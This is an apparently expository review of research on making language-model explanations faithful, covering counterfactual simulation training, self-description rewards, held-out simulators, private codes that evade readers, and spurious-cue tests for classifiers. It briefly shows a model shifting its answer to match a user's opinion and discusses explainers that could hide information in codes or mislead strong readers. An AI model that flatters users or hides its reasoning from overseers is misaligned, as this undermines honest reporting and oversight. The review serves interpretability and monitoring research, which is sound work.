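Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used such a reward in February. The explanation is the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. One version of the training uses planted cues:

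1. Add a cue to a multiple-choice question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. The changed input is the same question without the cue.
2. Have the model answer both questions.
3. Show the simulator the first question with the model's reasoning and answer, and ask it to predict the answer to the second.
4. If the simulator is wrong, have an untrained copy of the model rewrite the reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator gets it right.
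5. Train the model to make the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

The training gives extra weight to cases in which the reasoning changes whether the simulator is right, compared with seeing the answer alone.

Hase and Potts score the result with the geometric mean of two rates:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false positive rate})}$$

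Recall is the share of influential cues that the simulator detects, and a false positive is a cue that it wrongly labels influential. The score combines the two so that a simulator that labels every cue influential, or none, gets zero. Training raised the score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On SNLI, recall rose from 12 to 87 percent, with false positives below 3 percent.

Another version of the training uses questions that a language model changes freely. Hase and Potts kept only those on which the simulator and the explained model would give different answers, so the simulator couldn't succeed by giving its own answer. The improvement was only about 2 points. The benefit of seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI, and from 1.5 to 3 on a set of questions about justice. On two other datasets, the simulator improved because the model's answers had changed, not because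 the model's reasoning had become more informative. This can happen because one network both classifies and explains, so training its explanations also changes the behaviour they explain.

One experiment suggests why planted cues are so much easier. Hase and Potts moved the cue to the changed question, so the model had to guess which cue to discuss and describe its effect in advance. An explanation that mentions answer keys doesn't help if the changed question cites a professor. Freely changed questions present the same problem, since the model can't predict which of its reasons will matter. Cues against an answer were also difficult. The score for these rose only from 53 to 57 percent, while the score for cues in favour of an answer rose from 34 to 72 percent.

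The improvement extended to cues and datasets that the model hadn't trained on. After training on general-knowledge questions, a smaller model's score on medical exam questions rose from 25 to 72 percent. These results cover new inputs but not new listeners. In the main experiments, the same simulator supplies both the reward and the test score. The method worked with simulators from two different companies, so a developer can train against either one, but this doesn't show that reasoning trained for one simulator helps the other.

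For the planted cues, I would not expect much of a transfer gap in any case.

The trained model's reasoning states the hint's influence in plain English. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's donut and says she thinks it wasn't. The model writes that the act was inconsiderate, then that it will adjust its response to fit her view. Anyone who reads that can predict what the model would answer without the hint. The 2-point gain on free questions is more doubtful, because an effect this small could be specific to one simulator.

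### Copies as judges and an outsider as reader

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained models to describe their own behaviour, then tested the descriptions on a model that had not supplied any of the training reward.

Their first experiment uses no listener. A language model learned to produce sequences of flips for 100 named coins with different biases, and to state the bias for half of them. The model was then trained on 40 of the other 50 coins, with a reward for stating biases that made its own flips probable. The formula for this reward always treats a stated bias of 0.7 as a 70 percent chance of heads, so the model cannot develop a private code. On the ten coins left out of this training, the $R^2$ between the stated biases and the model's actual flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match.

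In the second experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote a rule for how it handles a type of request, such as requests for hate speech. Separately, it responded to a request of that type. A jury of copies of the same model, each prompted with a different ethical theory, then judged whether the response followed the rule, and these judgments determined the reward. Pres and colleagues could train the rules to fit the responses, the responses to fit the rules, or both at once.

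Without precautions, the rules often became something like "be safe". Such a rule may be accurate by the model's own idea of safety, which copies of the model share, but an outsider can't tell from it which requests the model will refuse. Pres and colleagues reduced the problem by requiring the rule to specify what the model will and won't generate and under what conditions, and by using jurors with conflicting theories, who should disagree about a vague rule. The training data also have to include requests that the model refuses. Another model, Qwen3-8B, complied with so many requests that a vague rule could score as well as a precise one.

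The outside reader was Gemini-2.5-Flash. It predicted whether Llama would refuse or comply with 400 borderline requests, with and without the rule. The measure is the gain in accuracy as a share of the largest gain possible:

$$\frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Training the rules raised the score for how much they help Gemini from −0.09 to 0.81. If Gemini were right 60 percent of the time without a rule, a score of 0.81 would mean it was right 92 percent of the time with one. In another test, Gemini used the rules to write requests that Llama should refuse. Llama refused 36 percent of the requests written with the untrained rules and 92 percent of those written with the trained rules.

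This is good evidence of transfer to another model family, although Gemini also wrote the requests and no people read the rules. Training the responses instead of the rules also raised the jury's satisfaction, but Gemini's score fell to −0.29, meaning it predicted worse with the rules than without them. The rules were still vague, so Llama's jurors could judge the responses consistent with them even when Gemini had predicted different ones.

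### A reward learned from people's decisions

If people are the intended readers, the most direct approach is to base the reward on what people do. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for the task of telling whether a person or an AI wrote a short text.

They first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who saw each text with an explanation by an existing language model. The explanations gave hints about what to look for but didn't state a verdict. People were right only 51.3 percent of the time. Shu and colleagues then trained five small networks to predict people's decisions from a language model's internal representation of the text and explanation. The average of the five predictions is the simulator. If it gives probability $q$ to a person making the right decision, the reward for the explanation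 is

$$\max(1 + \log q,\; -5)$$

The logarithm punishes explanations that would make most people confidently wrong, and the lower limit stops a few extreme predictions from dominating.

On texts it hadn't trained on, the simulator predicted people's decisions 71.0 percent of the time. Shu and colleagues compare this with a ceiling of 72.9 percent, which they get by predicting the majority decision for every pair of text and explanation. But each pair had only about four decisions, and four coin flips agree with their own majority about 69 percent of the time, so that ceiling is not very informative. A more useful baseline is to always predict that people will answer "human", which would be right about 60 percent of the time. The simulator had learned something about the volunteers, but it was far from a perfect substitute for them.

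Training explanations with a reward from a network helped human listeners. In a randomized experiment, people reading the trained explanations were right an estimated 63.7 percent of the time. Shu and colleagues put this 8 to 12 percent above the alternatives, which included training the explainer to be right itself and training it on preferences from an AI judge, the same Qwen 3.6 model that the explainer was built from. Because the final listeners were people, the result can't be due to quirks of the network alone.

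However, the target is the text's true origin rather than a classifier's output. The reward could use a classifier's output instead, but nobody has shown that the result would be the same. The explanations may also succeed by revealing the explainer's verdict. An explainer that can recognise AI writing might tell readers to look for formulaic phrasing when the text is AI-written and for odd personal details when it isn't. Readers would then do better by following the hint, without getting better at judging texts themselves.

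### Help for weak simulators, harm for strong ones

In August, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) reported in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that the same trained explanations can help one held-out listener and mislead another. They built a system that looks for odd behaviour by language models, edits the prompts to find the cause, and then writes a report on the causes and the evidence for them. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when its parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

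Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, to explain their own behaviour. The training used no reward from a simulator, so all five simulators in the test were held-out listeners. They ranged from the fairly small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Each simulator read a conversation, with or without the model's explanation, and judged whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

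The explanations helped none of the simulators before training, but after training they helped the weak ones and hurt the strong ones. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to confident, specific claims in the explanations about what would change the behaviour, many of which were wrong. A separate test with planted cues supports this. When users gave their own opinion before asking a question, the smaller trained model's explanations attributed its answer to that opinion in 84 percent of the cases where the opinion had affected the answer and 82 percent of the cases where it hadn't.

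The same explanations can help a weak simulator and hurt a strong one. Suppose, for example, that explanations point to the right prediction 65 percent of the time and every simulator follows them. A weak simulator that would be right 55 percent of the time without them gains 10 percentage points, while a strong one that would be right 80 percent of the time loses 15. A strong simulator could avoid the loss by ignoring explanations it has reason to doubt, but the strong simulators tested evidently didn't do so often enough.

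Karvonen and colleagues contrast their finding with that of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne and colleagues, 2026), which reports that models' explanations of themselves help predict their behaviour. Mayne and colleagues had models explain classifications of structured tables, while Karvonen and colleagues had them explain strange behaviour and mistakes in open-ended conversations. Mayne and colleagues evaluated explanations without training them, so the fairest comparison is with the Qwen models before training, whose explanations made no difference to any simulator.

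The difference in tasks could reasonably explain this. A table has a limited number of columns, so an explanation that names the important ones will apply to many changed inputs. A long conversation can be edited in many more ways, so a correct explanation may not cover the edit being tested. Hase and Potts's large gain on planted cues and small gain on free questions fit the same pattern. Karvonen and colleagues' test may therefore understate what their models learned. When a behaviour had a single clear trigger, the trained models named it more often than the untrained ones, though the same system produced both the training reports and the reference answers for this check.

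### What more listeners can remove

Training with several partners instead of one doesn't prevent a private code on its own. The reconstruction loss becomes a sum with one term for each partner, and no term changes if the explainer permutes its words and every partner undoes the permutation. Minimizing the sum therefore favours English no more than minimizing a single partner's loss does. Using several partners can remove habits that only one of them would pick up, but the whole group can still learn a code together. Replacing old partners with fresh ones during training favours codes that are easy to learn, but a private code can also be very easy to learn, such as one that uses "film" to mean positive.

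A frozen listener that knows English does change the result, because it can't undo the permutation. Even one such listener in the group is enough to penalize a code. The explainer could still find words that sway this particular listener for no good reason, as Hsia and colleagues did with EVAL-X. Using frozen listeners from several model families makes this harder, since a trick has to work on all of them. Copies of one model, like the jury in *Self-CTRL*, offer much less protection.

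How the rewards are combined also matters. With the invented simulators above, a group of two weak listeners and one strong one would have an average gain of $(10 + 10 - 15)/3$, or 1.7 points, so training on the average would reward explanations that mislead the strong listener. Rewarding the smallest gain would avoid this, but one incompetent listener could then keep the reward low even when the explanations help the others.

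No mixture of listeners removes label leakage, because every listener can understand a message that states the answer in plain English. The developer has to change the task to make such a message useless, either by testing students on inputs without explanations, as Fernandes and colleagues did, or by asking about changed inputs, as Hase and Potts did.

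## What successful transfer shows about the classifier's reasoning

Suppose an explainer passes every check for a private code. People and models that never trained with it can recover the classifier's output from its messages. It is tempting to conclude that the messages give the classifier's reasons. Written out, the argument has three steps:

1. Held-out listeners predict the classifier's output from the message.
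2. So the message carries public information about the output, meaning information that anyone who reads the language can use.
3. So the message reports why the classifier produced that output.

The step from 1 to 2 holds as long as the listeners couldn't have guessed the output without the message. The step from 2 to 3 doesn't hold, because the success rate depends on the classifier only through its outputs, $C(x_n)$. An explainer without access to the classifier's weights or activations can succeed with English readers by sending the most flattering word from each positive review. The classifier may have relied on that word, but the explainer would have picked it by luck.

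The listeners' success is evidence that the message makes sense to them as a sign of the output, which is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. It doesn't establish what they call faithfulness, because that depends on what happened inside the classifier, which the listeners never saw.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn against inferring that an explanation is faithful from how well people perform with it. In their fictional example, a system highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the classifier more when the highlights look sensible, so they get better at deciding when to rely on it, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg think plausible but unfaithful explanations may be the worst kind when, for example, a judge uses a program that predicts reoffending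 and believes that its explanations reflect its reasoning.

### Four test cases

A message that only names the label, such as "The classifier's answer is positive", transfers perfectly but gives no reason for the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, discuss a disguised version, which they call a Trojan explanation. It carries information in a way the reader wouldn't expect, such as by highlighting words near the start of a text for one label and near the end for another.

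One study examined three methods in which a selector picks words from a text and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. To test whether the positions of the selected words could reveal the label, the study trained another network to guess the output from only those positions. On news articles with four possible topics, this network was right 35 to 42 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The study doesn't claim that the predictors used the positions, and some of the result may come from article length, which the positions also reveal. A held-out reader would fail with a code based on position and succeed with a plain English sentence that conveys the label, but neither would explain why the classifier chose that label.

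A message can also consist of sentiment words that anyone can interpret, even though the classifier based its decision on another cue. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. It has also learned to select words like those that people highlight, and people would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. So it decides the review is negative because of "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which answers negative. Any English reader would give the same answer from that word, but the classifier's output would have been positive if the review had been about Hawaii.

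Training for held-out listeners could make this problem worse. A frozen reader is more likely to infer a negative label from "disappointed" than from "Iran", so a reward based on its accuracy would favour the unfaithful message.

The classifier's full weights are the opposite case. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* points out that they are perfectly faithful but hardly help people predict anything. Most of the classifiers in Treviso and Martins's human test had around a million weights or fewer. At five seconds per weight, a person would need 58 days without a break to use each of a million weights once, but a computer could simply run them. The success rate would therefore be close to chance for a person and 100 percent for a computer, although the explanation is equally faithful in both cases.

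Two classifiers can agree on every test input for different reasons. Suppose one relies on words of praise and blame, and the other relies on a star rating printed at the end of each review. In a test set of 200 reviews, the stars always match the words, so the classifiers give the same 200 outputs. If the explainer sends "excellent" for every positive review, its success rate is the same for both classifiers, but the message is faithful only to the first classifier's reasoning.

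You could fix the argument by assuming that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the model assumption. They find that much of the work on faithfulness, including forward simulation, relies on it, and they leave open whether it is valid. If "the same predictions" means the same outputs on a finite test set, the star rating is a counterexample.

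### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a similar argument about NLAs. A successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, but they argue that it doesn't show whether the description is right about what the activation does.

One of their examples describes a state as one that "fires on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the part about the words alone. If you replaced the other part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording moved the reconstructed activation, whether or not the claim was true.

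In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a feature associated with Texas that became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong about what the Texas feature did, the experiment could have shown it, but a reconstruction score couldn't have. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first helps explain how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

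The argument is even stronger for explanations of a classifier, because a message about a two-label classifier only has to convey one bit. An NLA description must at least contain a lot of information, since it has to distinguish one activation from a very large number of others.

One objection is that editing an NLA's description can change what the model does. In an experiment like the one with the rhyming couplet, researchers changed "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized" in the description, and the model's outputs changed accordingly. Šekrst and Geld accept that the experiment identifies a state that affects the model's choice. But that state might be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a particular output, and the edit would have the same effect in each case.

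Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such descriptions help in practice. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the other model's behaviour. Opus could consult an NLA or one of two other tools that read activations. Its predictions were no more accurate with any of the tools than with the conversation alone. The NLA's descriptions almost always mentioned both the part of the prompt being edited and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that did change the behaviour.

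You would expect this if the descriptions identify states without explaining what those states do. But the training objective can't be the whole reason, because one of the other tools was trained to answer questions about activations instead of reconstructing them, and it didn't help either. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations may not contain enough information about causes, or that current tools fail to extract it.

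### Predictions about changed inputs

The best reply to all this is to make listeners predict more than the output being explained. An explanation can help them predict what happens when the input changes only if it contains information about what the output depends on. Šekrst and Geld accept a version of this idea and propose giving a description credit in proportion to the number of correct predictions it makes about the model's behaviour under intervention.

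The reply deals with most of the test cases. Naming the label no longer helps, because the listener already knows it. A reader who sees "disappointed" will probably predict, wrongly, that changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" makes no difference. Changing the stars but not the words separates the two classifiers that agreed on all 200 reviews. The test doesn't help with the full weights, which people still can't use.

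A classifier with two possible outputs can produce $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ patterns of outputs on ten changed inputs, but only two on a single input. An explanation that lets listeners predict all ten outputs is therefore much less likely to be wrong about what affects the classifier's output than one that lets them predict a single output. This holds only if the changes are varied, because ten edits that each replace one word of praise with another test almost the same thing.

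For this reason, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* measures generality as well as accuracy:

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\,[\alpha(x', x'')]$$

Here $x'$ and $x''$ are two changed inputs for which the explanation implies an answer, and $\alpha$ is their similarity. "Humans do not consume meat" has higher generality than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it applies to more varied questions. The study also found that the accuracy of people's predictions did not correlate with how plausible they found the explanations, so the test measures something that plausibility ratings do not.

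But this kind of test can miss causes that the explanation leaves out. In that study, a language model wrote the changed questions to be relevant to the explanation, and the researchers discarded those for which the explanation implied no answer. Consider a classifier that answers positive only if a review contains a word of praise and has a high star rating. The explanation "excellent" would pass a test that replaces "excellent" with "tedious", because the output would change as expected. If the edits are all based on the explanation, the star rating may never be changed. It would be better to choose some edits without looking at the explanation.

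Even a complete set of edits would only test behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, "not an explanation of the model's internal computation". Two networks could respond identically to every possible edit and still compute their answers in different ways. The difference may not matter to someone disputing a decision, who mainly wants to know what would have changed it, but it matters to an auditor looking for a hidden objective that hasn't yet affected any output the auditor can see.

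An explanation that improves predictions across varied edits, including edits chosen independently of it, is probably right about what the output depends on for inputs like those tested. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and as something that can differ between models, tasks and regions of the input space.

### When held-out listeners fail

Failed transfer doesn't show that an explanation is unfaithful, because the listener may be too weak, or the explanation may be faithful but hard to use, as the classifier's full weights would be.

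An explanation can also be accurate but easy to misread. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that highlighted words could be a summary of everything the classifier used or just some evidence for a decision it had already made. A reader who mistakes such evidence for a summary will predict that changing any other word makes no difference, and will sometimes be wrong. The error comes from misreading the highlights, so a sentence of instructions might fix it.

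Testing the explanation without a reader can help narrow down the cause. If the explanation implies that deleting "film" will change the output, a researcher can delete the word and run the classifier again. An explanation that passes many such checks but doesn't help people is probably faithful but hard to use. These checks require an explanation with clear implications, so they would work for word weights or a decision tree but not for a vague sentence.

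### Two classifiers and a planted cue

A more direct experiment would use two classifiers that behave alike on ordinary inputs but differ when a planted cue changes. The star ratings could serve as the cue:

1. Add a star rating to every film review. Train classifier A on reviews with random stars, so that it learns to ignore them. Train classifier B on reviews where the stars always match the label but the text often doesn't.
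2. Collect ordinary reviews, in which the stars and text agree, and keep those that A and B label the same way. Check that reversing the stars changes B's output and not A's.
3. Use the same method to explain both classifiers' outputs on these reviews.
4. Ask one group of held-out listeners to recover the output from the message alone.
5. Show another group the review, output and message, and ask whether various edits would change the output. Include reversing the stars among them, without telling the listeners which edit matters.

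Let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the shares of answers predicting that reversing the stars will change the output of A and B. The measure of interest is

$$d = f_B - f_A$$

which is 1 if listeners always get this right. An explainer that sees only the review and the output receives the same information for both classifiers, so it has no basis for sending different messages. Its $d$ would be zero apart from chance, even if its success rate were 100 percent. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

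| Messages | Output recovered, A and B | $f_A$ | $f_B$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words of praise and blame for both | 97% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Words for A, stars for B | 97% | 10% | 90% | 80 points |

With 200 independent answers for each classifier, the 95 percent margin of error on $d$ would be at most about 10 points. The experiment should also use several trained copies of A and B, in case one copy behaves unusually.

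*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) tested parts of this design with a classifier deliberately trained to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Graduate students who had taken a machine learning course looked at ten of its predictions, including mistakes on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. After they also saw explanations, almost all identified the snow as the cue. The sample was small, and the experiment had no second classifier that ignored the snow.

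The results were less encouraging in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). The researchers put every bird in their training pictures against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The classifier could tell sky from bamboo 97 percent of the time with no animal in the picture. People who saw heatmaps varied widely in how willing they were to recommend the classifier, and they didn't convincingly reject it.

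Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) came closest to the full design in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained some image classifiers normally and others to rely on a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm the difference, they added the cue to images that a classifier had not assigned to the class associated with it. They counted a classifier as relying on the cue if this moved more than 85 percent of the images into that class, and as normal if it moved less than 10 percent.

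They then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely don't recommend) to 5 (definitely recommend). Only some participants knew about the possible cues. Some saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, some saw scores from TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a named concept, and some saw the training images that most influenced the output. A control group saw only the predictions. The table shows the median ratings.

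| | Normal, cues unknown | Cue-reliant, cues unknown | Normal, cues known | Cue-reliant, cues known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led people who didn't know about the cues to reject a classifier that relied on them. That's a fair reading of a median rating of 3, although SmoothGrad and TCAV did lower the rating by a point. People without explanations rated both classifiers 4. Participants didn't predict any outputs, so the study doesn't show whether they understood what the cue did.

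The study also compared the two kinds of classifier on images without the cue and found their heatmaps too similar to reveal the problem. But a cue-reliant classifier may use ordinary features when the cue is missing, and then a faithful heatmap should look ordinary. This is a reason to put stars on every review.

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) dispute the pessimistic conclusion. They found that the similarity scores Adebayo and colleagues used hardly distinguished ideal heatmaps from random noise (0.991 and 0.996). So they used a trained network as the reader instead. For each cue, they trained 100 classifiers that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained the network on explanations from 70 classifiers of each kind to tell the two kinds apart, and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each.

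With integrated-gradients heatmaps, the network was right 72 to 83 percent of the time on pictures of flat shapes and 99 to 100 percent of the time on pictures of three-dimensional ones. For the three-dimensional shapes, it did almost as well on images that lacked the cue and came from unrelated classes. Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of the cue in the heatmaps for those images.

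The heatmaps evidently contain information that people miss. But the network had labelled examples from 140 classifiers for the same cue, which nobody inspecting a new classifier would have. It may also have learned to recognise a side effect of the training that carries no information about what the cue was. It only had to identify the kind of classifier, so its score doesn't show whether the heatmaps would help anyone predict what happens when the cue changes.
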